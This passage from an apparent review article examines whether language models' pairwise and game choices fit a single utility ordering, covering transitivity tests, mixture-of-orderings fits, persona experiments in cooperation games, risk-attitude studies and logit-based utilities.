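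A sensible language model's answers to the open questions should then depend on both attributes, while its bets should depend only on the risk. A two-dimensional model should therefore predict its choices clearly better than a one-dimensional one, and the second number should matter only for the open questions. If the bets also changed with the patient's willingness to be treated, that would be a problem for the belief account, because his willingness has no bearing on whether he is ill. If one number still predicted everything as well as two, the language model would be either ignoring the benefit of screening or combining it with the risk into a single score that it used even for bets.

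## Pairwise choices that no single ordering explains

Smolin and Wilder found no detectable gain from a second number per case. But in research on pairwise choices, where a language model picks one of two items, several orderings of the items often predict the choices better than one. To compare the two results, we need to know what a single ordering rules out, and that depends heavily on what we assume about noise.

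### One score for each item

In the *Bradley-Terry model*, each item $i$ has a score $\theta_i$, and the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$p_{ij}=\sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}.$$

In this model, an item that leads by two points wins 88% of the time, wherever the two items are on the scale. Makhijani and Ugander (2018) explain in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* that this is a random utility model in which the noise added to each score has a Gumbel distribution. Thurstone's model uses normally distributed noise instead. In the standard forms of both models, the noise is independent across items and has the same variance for every item.

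Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used Thurstone's approach to ask whether language models have coherent values. They compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. In most experiments they put each prompt to the model ten times at temperature 1, and they presented every pair in both orders. They then fitted

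$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each outcome has a mean $\mu$ and its own standard deviation $\sigma$, so this version doesn't assume equal noise.

The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately in larger models. The chance that three outcomes formed a cycle, with the model preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, dropped below 1% in the largest models. If a model chose at random between each pair, a quarter of triples would form cycles.

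For some pairs, some models answered "A" whichever outcome had that label. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when forced to choose. Averaging the choices across both orders turns such a pair into a 50-50 split, and utilities fitted to these averages predicted held-out choices much better.

Other researchers have since adopted the method. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applies it to 144 scenarios, collecting ten answers for each of the 10,296 possible pairs. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports held-out accuracy above 85% in all 28 combinations of model and subject.

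Mazeika and colleagues count a prediction as accurate if the predicted and observed rates are on the same side of 50%. A prediction of 95% is therefore counted as accurate even if the model chooses that outcome only 55% of the time. High accuracy shows that a single ordering predicts which outcome the model chooses more often in most pairs, but the predicted rates could still be far off.

### Seven models and four lists of items

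Chawla and colleagues tested the rates on seven models with publicly available weights, using four lists of 50 items each. The questions for two of the lists have factual answers: which of two US cities has more people, and which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life. The other two questions are which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The car dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, an experiment in which people judged what a self-driving car should do.

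Fifty items make 1,225 pairs. Each model compared every pair under four wordings of the instructions and in both orders, with randomly drawn letters as labels. Two of the wordings gave the model a role, such as professional comedian.

The test relies on strong stochastic transitivity. If a model usually chooses A over B and B over C, it must choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Chawla and colleagues ranked the items by *Borda count*, an item's average rate of winning against the other 49. For every three items $i$, $j$ and $k$, from highest to lowest, they measured how far the rate for the outer pair fell short, and averaged over all 19,600 triples:

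$$D=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(i,j,k)\in T}\max\big(\max(p_{ij},p_{jk})-p_{ik},\,0\big).$$

A triple adds 0.05 to the sum if the rates for its two neighbouring pairs are 80% and 70% and the rate for its outer pair is 75%. It adds nothing if the outer rate is 85%.

Because $D$ counts only shortfalls, sampling noise alone makes it positive. To estimate how large it would be by chance, Chawla and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts each choice rate from the gap between the two Borda counts. They used isotonic regression, which requires only that the curve never fall as the gap grows. Rates from such a curve always satisfy strong transitivity, since the gap between $i$ and $k$ is at least as large as the gap between either neighbouring pair. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from the curve and checked how often the simulated deficit was at least as large as the observed one.

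The observed deficit was significantly larger than in the simulations for nearly all combinations of model and list. Pooling different wordings could produce this by itself, so the test was repeated within each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The deficits remained, and most had the smallest p-value possible with 1,000 simulations. But their size varied widely. The median excess over the simulated average was 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine and 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, which is statistically significant but practically zero.

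The Borda gap only approximates the gap between the underlying scores, and it does so best when the scores are not too spread out. The chance level of $D$ is therefore somewhat uncertain, but probably not uncertain enough to explain an excess like OLMo's.

### How consistent orderings can form a cycle

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model has several orderings, each of them consistent, and that different ones govern different choices. They point out that these models learn from text by millions of people with incompatible values. The idea also has a long history in voting theory, where a group of consistent voters can produce inconsistent majorities. Suppose that one of three orderings governs each choice:

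| Ordering, best to worst | Share of choices | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% | yes | yes | no |
| B, C, A | 35% | no | yes | yes |
| C, A, B | 25% | yes | no | yes |
| Overall rate | | 65% | 75% | 60% |

The majority choices form a cycle, although every ordering is transitive. Strong transitivity would require the model to choose A over C at least 75% of the time, but it does so only 40% of the time. GPT-OSS 20B showed a similar pattern on the Moral Machine. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

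The mixture model that Chawla and colleagues fitted allows for noise in each ordering. For each choice, it draws ordering $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. It then guesses with probability $\alpha_k$ and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry model with that ordering's scores:

$$p_{ij}=\sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})\right].$$

The guessing term is there because language models often decline to choose in difficult cases, or state that they are picking at random.

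If choices are noisy, two orderings are enough to produce a cycle, even if one is the exact reverse of the other. Suppose 43% of choices follow the order A, B, C without error. The other 57% follow the reverse order with some error, preferring C to B and B to A 80% of the time and C to A 94% of the time. Overall, the model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each about 54% of the time. The number of orderings needed to fit the choices therefore depends on how much noise the fit allows in each ordering.

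There are also cycles that no mixture of orderings can produce, however many orderings it includes. Each ordering is consistent with at most two of the three choices "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so in any mixture the rates of the three choices add up to at most 200%. If a model made each of these choices 80% of the time, the total would be 240%, which exceeds that limit.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* reports a general test of this kind. Five models each judged which of two moral violations was worse, in twelve sets of choices that differed in the severity of the violations and the order of the options. Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted a single ordering with errors, so the other 24 contained a true cycle. A mixture of orderings fitted 13 of the 60, so it cannot explain the cycles in at least 11 of those 24 sets. The models answered without reasoning first, so the result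 may not hold for models that reason before answering.

When the researchers averaged each model's choice rates over its twelve sets, the averages for four of the five models fitted both a single ordering and a mixture of orderings. Gemini's average fitted a mixture even though none of its twelve sets did separately, so averaging can hide inconsistency as well as create it. Chawla and colleagues pooled the four wordings and both orders before fitting their mixture. Their separate tests show that pooling does not cause the transitivity deficits, but some of the fitted orderings could still reflect differences between wordings.

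### What unequal noise can explain

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the deficits, however noisy it is. This holds only if the noise is independent and equally large for every item. Suppose that items A, B and C have mean scores of 2, 1 and 0, and that their noise is normal and independent, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 10:

| Choice | Gap between means | Standard deviation of the difference | Rate |
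|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.14 | almost 100% |
| B over C | 1 | 10 | 54% |
| A over C | 2 | 10 | 58% |

Strong transitivity requires a rate of almost 100% in the last row, so this triple has a deficit of 0.42. A single ordering still fits the choices, however. The deficit arises because the model chooses consistently between A and B but almost at random when C is one of the options.

The 58% rate in the example does satisfy two less strict conditions defined in *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026). *Weak* stochastic transitivity requires only that the model choose A over C at least half the time. *Moderate* stochastic transitivity requires this rate to exceed the smaller of the other two rates, unless all three are equal.

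This is no accident. Let $d_{xy}$ be the standard deviation of the difference between the noise in $x$ and the noise in $y$. Standard deviations obey the triangle inequality, so $d_{AC}\le d_{AB}+d_{BC}$. If the means are in the order A, B, C, then

$$\frac{\mu_A-\mu_C}{d_{AC}}\;\ge\;\frac{(\mu_A-\mu_B)+(\mu_B-\mu_C)}{d_{AB}+d_{BC}}\;\ge\;\min\left\{\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{d_{AB}},\,\frac{\mu_B-\mu_C}{d_{BC}}\right\}.$$

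With normal noise, a larger ratio means a higher choice rate, so the rate for the outer pair is never below the smaller of the other two. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) covers this case, known as the probit model, in a more general result. A single ordering with normal noise can therefore violate strong transitivity but cannot produce a true cycle.

Chawla and colleagues describe the model of Mazeika and colleagues as having equal noise, but it has a separate standard deviation for each outcome, and Chawla and colleagues' test does not rule it out. Both studies could be right about the same language model, such as Qwen 2.5 14B, which they both tested. In the example above, a single ordering correctly predicts which item the model favours in all three pairs, so its accuracy is 100% despite the large deficit.

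True cycles like the one in GPT-OSS 20B are better evidence against a single ordering, but they are not conclusive. Makhijani and Ugander describe the Efron dice, a set of four dice with unusual numbers on their faces:

- A: 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0
- B: 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3
- C: 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2
- D: 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1

Die A beats die B two thirds of the time, and B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A just as often. Each die has a fixed distribution, and the rolls are independent. The cycle is possible because A and C have lopsided distributions. If the noise in every score were independent and symmetric, the difference between two noisy scores would be symmetric around the gap between the underlying scores, so the item with the higher underlying score would win at least half the time.

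For the tests within fixed wordings and orders, Chawla and colleagues report the strong-transitivity deficit and a second measure based on a product rule that holds under the Bradley-Terry model. Both can be large even when the data contain no cycles, so a count of true cycles would be more informative than the average deficit.

### How many orderings the fits contain

Chawla and colleagues allowed up to five orderings and summarised the fitted weights in an *effective component count*:

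$$k_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k \pi_k\log\pi_k\Big).$$

The count is 1 if one ordering governs every choice and 5 if all five orderings have equal weight. For the human answers to the Moral Machine, the fit gave three orderings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which makes the count 2.57. The table shows the counts for the language models, with an asterisk where the fit's sampling algorithm did not converge properly.

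| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

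Something other than a mixture of orderings must cause at least part of the deficit. If mixing were the only cause, a model with a large deficit should need several orderings. Gemma 4 31B needs only one on the Moral Machine, where it spares children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals, but its choices still fail the transitivity test, with a median excess of 0.033. On the half-lives, OLMo 3 7B has one ordering and an excess of 0.077, while DeepSeek-R1 14B has about four orderings and an excess of only 0.021. Eight of the 28 combinations of model and list needed only one ordering, and the choices in all eight failed the test.

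The highest counts are also hard to interpret. Two of them, 4.89 and 4.86, are close to the cap of five, so the data might support more orderings than the model allows. Chawla and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and report that it recovers the true orderings well for up to four components but less well for five. With five, the correlation between true and estimated scores was still 0.95 in one example, but the method estimated the orderings with small weights noticeably less accurately and underestimated the amount of guessing. The published intervals are very narrow, such as 4.86 to 4.91 for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the Moral Machine, but they reflect uncertainty about the weights assuming the mixture model is correct, which is in question.

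### Predicting pairs left out of the fit

A mixture with five orderings has 254 free parameters, compared with 50 for a single ordering with guessing, so it will fit the observed choices better even if it is wrong. Chawla and colleagues therefore split the 1,225 pairs at random into five groups, fitted each model to four of them and predicted the choice rates in the fifth. Each item still appears in about 39 of the pairs used for fitting, which is enough to estimate its scores.

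The mixture predicted at least as well as the single-ordering models in most combinations of language model and list. The gains were largest on the half-lives and the Moral Machine and were small or absent on jokes and city populations. Chawla and colleagues say that the posteriors for jokes and city populations are close to a single ordering, but in their own results five of the seven language models have counts of at least 1.6 on jokes, and OLMo 3 7B has a count of 4.86 on city populations. Because the mixture predicted little or no better on these two lists, a high count there is weak evidence that the extra orderings are real.

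On the other two lists, the improvement shows that the Bradley-Terry model misses some regularity in the choices. It doesn't show that the regularity consists of several orderings, because every single-ordering model in the comparison assumed equal noise for all items. Giving each item its own standard deviation, as Mazeika and colleagues do, would add about 50 parameters, while the mixture adds 204. If that model predicted the left-out pairs equally well, there would be little reason to prefer five orderings.

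### Other explanations for the same choices

These explanations are hard to tell apart because each choice comes from a separate conversation. The fit uses only the overall rate for each pair, so nothing shows whether any two choices followed the same ordering. The mixture can account for almost any departure from the Bradley-Terry model by adding orderings.

Two of the orderings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about city size, with a combined weight of 41%, put Denver third, nearly level with New York. The dominant ordering puts it 41st of the 50 cities. Denver is actually the 19th-largest US city. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to structured confusion about particular items. But a single ordering would produce much the same choices if the model's estimate of Denver's size varied widely from one conversation to the next. Denver would then be like item C in the example of unequal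 noise.

They also acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish a mixture from *correlated noise*, which arises when whatever raises one item's score tends to raise another's. Correlated noise is quite likely on the Moral Machine, because some items describe the same kind of person and differ only in whether that person is crossing legally. Suppose A is a doctor crossing illegally, B is a doctor crossing legally, and C is an executive. Their average scores for being sacrificed are 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1, but the noise for the two doctors has a correlation of 0.98, because anything that affects how the model scores doctors affects both.

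The difference between the doctors then has a standard deviation of only 0.2, so the model sacrifices A rather than B 84% of the time. It sacrifices B rather than C 56% of the time and A rather than C 61% of the time. Strong transitivity would require that last figure to be at least 84%, so these choices violate it, but a single ordering still explains them. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) describes models of such dependence that still give a single ranking of the items. Correlated normal noise cannot produce a true cycle either, because the earlier proof did not assume independence.

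Multi-attribute comparison, in which a model weighs several features of each item, can explain true cycles. For example, a model that chooses whichever person is better on two out of three features would have a single decision rule but no ordering.

### One model in both studies

Gemma 3 12B is the best point of comparison because both studies include it. Smolin and Wilder found no gain from a second latent dimension for it in any of their three domains. Chawla and colleagues found one ordering for it on jokes, half-lives and city populations, and about two orderings on the Moral Machine.

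The two results therefore agree on factual questions. A single ordering of cities gives each city one number, much as a single belief gives each patient one number. Neither result shows that the number is accurate or predicts well. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge of half-lives may settle on one uninformative ranking. Gemma 3 12B, however, failed the transitivity test on all four lists.

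The studies differ only on the Moral Machine, and Smolin and Wilder asked nothing comparable, because nearly all their prompts leave little room for the model's own values. If Gemma 3 12B has two ways of deciding whose life to save, questions about kidney disease wouldn't reveal them. But the two ways may not be coherent. One of the model's fitted orderings favours saving pregnant women but sacrificing children in strollers, and Chawla and colleagues could not match either ordering to a recognisable ethic.

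Explaining a model's choices about values doesn't always take more orderings than explaining its choices about facts. One ordering explains Gemma 3 12B's choices about jokes, while OLMo 3 7B's choices about city populations take nearly five. The contrast between the studies must therefore have other causes as well.

One difference between Smolin and Wilder's model and a mixture model is how they treat variation between samples. Suppose that Gemma 3 12B gives one patient a 30% chance of disease in half of its conversations and 12% in the other half, depending on its reasoning, and that it always gives another patient 20%. Smolin and Wilder's model would give the first patient a single latent value of about 21% and treat the variation as noise. If we instead asked which patient is more likely to be ill, a mixture model could describe the same behaviour with two orderings, one with the first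 patient on top and one with the second. Smolin and Wilder's experiments with separate pieces of reasoning showed that Gemma 3 12B does vary in this way. Their two-dimensional fit would probably have missed it, because its second number can't represent how scattered the answers about a patient are.

Model size may matter as well. Chawla and colleagues tested models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, while the best evidence for a single belief comes from more capable models such as GPT-5.6 Terra. Mazeika and colleagues found that cycles decline in larger models, which suggests that some of the inconsistency is a weakness of small ones. But greater size does not reliably remove it within the range that Chawla and colleagues tested. Qwen 3.6 35B had an excess deficit of 0.086 on the Moral Machine, almost the same as Gemma 3 12B.

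Smolin and Wilder's experiments with shared reasoning suggest a direct test of whether the choices come from a mixture of orderings. An experimenter could ask Gemma 3 12B to write what should decide who is sacrificed, then place that text before each of many Moral Machine comparisons. Repeating this with many texts would show whether the choices made after each text fit a single ordering. If choices made after the same text still formed cycles, switching between orderings from one text to another could not be the cause.

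## Choices compared across different tasks and models

A utility fitted to one set of choices may describe what a language model generally favours, or only a tendency that appears in that task. Using the fitted parameters to predict choices in another task can help show which it is. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) does this with three games about cooperation and fifteen preference tests, most of them taken from economics and psychology. Its Preference-Behavior Model has one set of parameters for what an agent values and another for its errors in acting on those values.

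### One utility for three games

In each game, a language model plays one to five rounds with a scripted partner. The prompt states the partner's rule. In every round, both players receive ten tokens and choose a whole number from 0 to 10. In the public goods game, the number is a contribution. Each contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the two players combined. In the collective-risk dilemma, both players may lose part of the tokens they kept if their joint contribution falls short of a threshold. In the common-pool resource dilemma, the number is the effort a player puts into extracting from a shared stock, which can collapse. The choices also change an environmental score, which the prompt shows separately from the tokens.

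Let $X$ be the model's total tokens, $Y$ the partner's total, $M$ a weighted average of the two, and $E$ the total environmental score. The utility $U$ of an outcome is then given by

$$U=\frac{\theta_m M+\theta_{env}E-\theta_{eq}|X-Y|}{10},\qquad M=(1-\theta_a)X+\theta_a Y,$$

where $\theta_m$, $\theta_{env}$ and the absolute value of $\theta_{eq}$ add up to 1.

Here $\theta_m$ is the weight on tokens and $\theta_a$ is the partner's share of that weight, so an agent with $\theta_a=0$ is selfish and one with $\theta_a=0.5$ counts both players equally. An agent with a positive $\theta_{eq}$ dislikes inequality, and one with a negative $\theta_{eq}$ likes it. An agent with $\theta_a=0$, $\theta_m=0.4$ and $\theta_{env}=0.6$ would give up at most 1.5 of its own tokens for one environmental unit.

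This utility combines four motives into one number for each outcome. The rules of the game determine $X$, $Y$ and $E$, and the weights are the same in every scenario. The weights therefore describe the language model rather than the scenario, and they define a single ordering of outcomes. We would need a second ordering only if the weights changed from one choice to the next.

To choose, the agent values each action $a$ in one of two ways. The one-step value $q_{\text{one}}$ is the expected change in utility in the current round. The full-horizon value $q_{\text{full}}$ adds the best utility the agent can expect from later rounds, multiplied by a discount factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1 for each round of delay. For either planning mode $r$, the choice probabilities are

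$$p_r(a)=\frac{\exp\{\beta q_r(a)+bR_a\}}{\sum_{a'}\exp\{\beta q_r(a')+bR_{a'}\}},$$

where $R_a$ is 1 if $a$ repeats the previous action and 0 otherwise. A larger precision $\beta$ makes the agent choose the best action more reliably, and a positive $b$ makes it repeat itself. The full rule is

$$P(a)=(1-\epsilon)\big[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{full}}(a)+\omega\,p_{\text{one}}(a)\big]+\frac{\epsilon}{11}.$$

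The agent lapses with probability $\epsilon$ and picks one of the eleven actions at random. Otherwise, it looks only one step ahead with probability $\omega$.

If an agent plans ahead only some of the time, it ranks the actions in two different ways, as in the mixtures of orderings in the previous section. A mixture fit could therefore find two orderings in an agent with only one set of values.

### How an error can pass for a preference

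Suppose a public goods game lasts one round, the partner's contribution is fixed and the environment is not at stake. Each token the model contributes returns 0.6 to the model and gives the partner 0.8. A selfish agent loses 0.4 tokens for each token it contributes, so its best choice is to contribute nothing. But if its precision is only 10, it contributes 1.9 tokens on average. Since it cannot contribute less than 0, its only possible error is to contribute too much, which looks like generosity.

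Another agent gives a quarter of its material weight to the partner and has a precision of 40. For this agent, each contributed token is worth $-0.75\times0.4+0.25\times0.8=-0.1$. Multiplying by the precision gives the same result for both agents, since $10\times(-0.4)=40\times(-0.1)$. They therefore choose each contribution with exactly the same probability, and no amount of data from this game could distinguish them. Changing the partner's return does:

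| Partner's return per token | Selfish, precision 10 | Partly altruistic, precision 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.9 tokens | 1.9 tokens |
| 0.6 | 1.9 tokens | 1.2 tokens |

Abels and colleagues vary these returns across scenarios, along with the initial payoffs, the environmental stakes and the number of rounds. Where the data don't settle the question, their prior favours the altruistic explanation. The prior on $1/\beta$ is half-normal with a scale of 0.05, and its density is about 6.5 times as high at a precision of $\beta = 40$ as at $\beta = 10$.

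If we ignore later rounds, we can mistake a lack of short-sightedness for altruism. In a longer game with the original returns, for example, the partner might copy the model's previous contribution. Each token the model contributes then lowers its payoff by 0.4 now and raises it by 0.8 in the next round. A selfish agent that plans ahead will contribute all ten tokens in every round except the last if its discount factor is above 0.5.

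Abels and colleagues acknowledge that fitting both sets of parameters together does not guarantee a unique way to separate values from errors. A wrong belief about the partner could also distort the fitted values, which is one reason they disclosed the partner's rule.

### Which parameters improve the predictions

Abels and colleagues ran Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B with 24 written personas. One persona cares only about the environment, and another wants both a high payoff for itself and greater inequality. The researchers set target values for the weights of 23 personas, and the remaining one cares about nothing in the game. A control condition had no persona. They ran 500 scenarios for each combination of model, persona and game, including 100 that they ran ten times each. They fitted each combination separately and predicted choices in scenarios left out of the fit.

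The full model has eight free parameters, three for values and five for errors. The table shows the four simpler models that Abels and colleagues compared it with.

| Values | Planning and errors | What the full model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Set to the persona's targets | Full planning, almost no errors | All eight fitted parameters |
| Set to the persona's targets | All five error parameters fitted | Fitted values |
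| Set to the persona's targets | Full planning, only precision fitted | Fitted values and four error parameters |
| Fitted | Full planning, almost no errors | All five error parameters |

The full model generally predicted better than the first of these, and significantly better than the second and third on every measure in all three games. The comparison in the second row is the most useful for the value parameters, because both models can make the same kinds of error. It shows that the language models' choices differ systematically from the numerical targets. Abels and colleagues did not remove the four motives one at a time, so the comparison does not show that all four are needed.

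The rival model in the last row drops all the error parameters and fixes precision at 10,000, so the odds of it choosing an action worth just 0.01 tokens less than the best one are about 1 in 22,000. This rival will therefore predict poorly for any language model whose answers vary. It also did worse on choice accuracy, which does not penalise overconfidence, so assuming near-perfect choice probably distorted its fitted values as well. Because the error parameters were all removed together, we can't tell whether discounting, one-step planning, repetition and lapses each improve the predictions. A model with fitted values and fitted precision, which has only four parameters, would be a much stronger rival, but the comparison does not include one.

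The results from the control condition suggest that fewer motives are sometimes enough to describe the choices. Without a persona, the fitted altruism and inequality weights were close to zero in every game. The environmental weight was also close to zero for all three models in the common-pool game, and for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game. In those cases, the fitted preferences depended almost entirely on the model's own payoff.

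With personas, the fitted weights broadly followed the instructions. Their correlations with the targets ranged from 0.87 to 0.92 across the games, but extreme personas contribute a lot to these figures. Differences between moderate personas were harder to recover. For example, material-weight targets of one third and one half gave average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48. The persona that cares only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma but 0.42 in the common-pool game.

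### Transfer between games

Abels and colleagues then used all eight parameters from one game to predict choices in another, recalculating only the value of each action under the new rules. They compared these predictions with those of an agent that has the persona's target values and plans almost perfectly. The transferred model usually predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as this agent did. It did slightly worse for Qwen in the common-pool game and for Muse when parameters from the common-pool game were used to predict choices in the public goods game.

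The transferred model also gave the actual choices a higher probability in every comparison, but mainly because the other agent assigns almost no probability to errors. It had mixed success predicting the resulting payoffs and environmental scores. Parameters from the collective-risk dilemma transferred best for all three language models. Abels and colleagues suggest that this is because contributing in that game has an immediate cost, as in the public goods game, and can prevent a collective loss, as in the common-pool game.

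These results are good evidence that something carries over between games, but not that the values do. The error parameters are transferred along with the values, and knowing how erratic a language model is in one game could by itself improve predictions in another. An agent with the target values and the transferred error parameters would be a fairer comparison. The persona also appears in both prompts, so some agreement between the games is expected even if a model has no lasting priorities of its own. However, the inequality weights generally correlated more strongly between games than with the targets, which suggests that the models depart from the instructions in similar ways in different games.

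### Weak transfer from preference tests

The fifteen preference tests present 220 menus in all. In some, the model divides tokens between itself and a passive recipient. In others, it chooses between keeping tokens and supporting an environmental cause. Abels and colleagues fitted the same utility function to these choices, with precision and lapses as the only error parameters.

In the control condition, all three language models gave about equal weight to their own and the recipient's tokens in the tests, but almost no weight to the partner's tokens in the games. They also gave the environment much more weight in the tests than in the games. In the last round of each game, there is no future to discount or plan for. Yet in that round, in all nine combinations of model and game, the language model earned more for itself than its values from the tests predicted. Poor planning therefore can't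 explain the gap between the tests and the games.

The gap in environmental weights may arise partly because "environment" means different things in the tests and the games. In the tests, tokens go to a non-profit organisation or pay for the retirement of emission permits. In the games, the score is in experimental units with no stated value outside the game. A model could reasonably give more weight to the environmental benefit in the tests. The altruism gap is harder to explain this way because tokens for another party are at stake in both settings, though a partner who is also playing is different from a passive recipient. Abels and colleagues used only one description of each game, so the wording may matter too.

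The tests did better when the prompt included a persona. Their estimates then correlated with the targets at 0.83, slightly below the correlation for the games. So the tests can detect priorities stated in the prompt, but they poorly predict what these models do in the games when the prompt doesn't state any.

### Risk attitudes in three decision tasks

The utility in the three games is linear in the model's own tokens, so it cannot represent risk aversion. A model that contributed in the collective-risk dilemma only to avoid a gamble could appear to care about its partner or the environment. This may be one reason the control condition gave higher environmental weights in that game than in the common-pool game.

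Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, measured attitudes to risk directly. They gave six language models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone, assigning patients an urgency level and choosing a financial portfolio. In each task, the participant reported how risky the situation seemed and then chose among five ranked responses. The researchers fitted a curve giving the expected response $E(x)$, from 1 for the most cautious to 5 for the boldest, at each reported risk $x$ between 0 and 1. *Risk sensitivity* is the slope parameter of this curve, and *risk-attitude bias* is its average height:

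$$\int_0^1 E(x)\,dx.$$

Sensitivity and bias correspond roughly to the slope and the threshold in Smolin and Wilder's response functions. Five of the six models ranked in the same order of bias in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest model in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. The models' order of sensitivity changed from task to task.

Without Grok 4, the rankings agree perfectly, with a Kendall's $W$ of 1.00 ($p=0.017$) on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1. But Grok 4 was left out because it lowered the agreement. With it included, $W$ is 0.62 and $p$ is about 0.10. Six models are too few to establish a general pattern, though the rankings from the medical and financial tasks notably agree perfectly even with Grok 4 included.

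The measure also depends on the risk that the model reports. If a model reports a risk of 0.8 in situations that it treats like a risk of 0.5, its curve moves to the right and it appears more tolerant of risk than it is. Consistently overstating risk would produce the same ranking in every task, just as a consistent attitude to risk would.

### Poker at higher stakes

Rong, Huang and colleagues studied six other models playing no-limit Texas Hold'em in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026). They measured how often a model voluntarily entered a hand and how often it raised before the shared cards appeared. When six copies of the same model played together, GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands, while the three most cautious models entered about 18% to 23%. When different models played together, GPT-5.4, already the boldest, became bolder, Gemini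 3.1 Pro became more cautious, and the other four did not change significantly.

The researchers then increased the big blind, a compulsory bet, from 10 chips to 50, 100 and 200, while each player still started with 1,000 chips. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cut back most, mainly by entering fewer hands. GPT-5.4 mainly raised less often, and Gemini hardly changed. To predict how these models play at different stakes, we would therefore need to know how each one responds when the stakes rise, as well as having one number for its boldness.

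However, neither number clearly measures a preference. The best poker strategy depends on the size of the blinds relative to the players' chips, so whether a model changes its play may depend on whether it understands this. A model that enters too many hands may be overestimating its cards. Rong and colleagues measured the frequency of actions and did not fit beliefs or utilities that could separate these explanations.

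### Utilities read from inside the model

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, avoided some of this guesswork by reading the scores from which a model chooses its next word. A language model assigns a score, called a logit, to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. If $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $\tau$ is the temperature, the model produces that token with probability

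$$P(i)=\frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}.$$

This is exactly a random utility model in which the logits are the utilities and $\tau$ sets the size of the noise. Any logits fit such a model, however incoherent the choices, so evidence of a preference has to come from how the logits change from one menu to another.

Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between assets described by an expected return and a standard deviation, and to answer with a single letter. They read the logits for models with publicly available weights and estimated the utilities from repeated choices for the others. The models did almost perfectly on tests of whether their choices were transitive, whether they preferred assets with better returns or less risk, and whether they responded smoothly to gradual changes. All twelve were risk-averse, to different degrees.

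Irrelevant features also affected the scores. Moving an asset to a different position in the menu could change its value, and adding a clearly worse third asset could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two to the other. The formula alone cannot produce the second effect, because the ratio of two options' probabilities depends only on their own logits. The extra asset changes those logits by changing the prompt.

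A model can be coherent and still sensitive to position. Suppose that listing an option first raises its logit by 0.5 relative to the other option, and that the temperature is 1. If the better asset's logit would otherwise be 2 higher, the model chooses it 92% of the time when it is first and 82% when it is second. If the difference is only 0.2, these rates are 67% and 43%, so the model usually picks whichever asset is listed first. Buchanan and Foster likewise find that the instability affects choices only when the model is nearly indifferent. Position is a second influence on the choice, but it is a known feature of the prompt, so we can model it or average it out without giving each asset a second latent value.

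These results are for answers given without reasoning. Writing out a comparison of the assets first might make a model less sensitive to their position, or it might introduce new variation.

### Fitted weights and the models' own explanations

If a few weights predict a model's choices, we might expect the model to be able to report them. Freedman and Toni tested this with choices such as one between two drugs described by their efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each attribute was low, medium or high. If $d_f$ is the number of levels by which option A is better than option B on attribute $f$, the fitted model is

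$$\log\frac{\Pr(A)}{\Pr(B)}=\beta_0+\sum_f\beta_f d_f.$$

For example, suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5, safety has a weight of 1, and the intercept is zero. If drug A is one level better on efficacy, drug B is two levels better on safety, and they are otherwise equal, the log odds of choosing drug A are $1.5-2=-0.5$. The fit predicts drug B, and safety contributes most to that choice.

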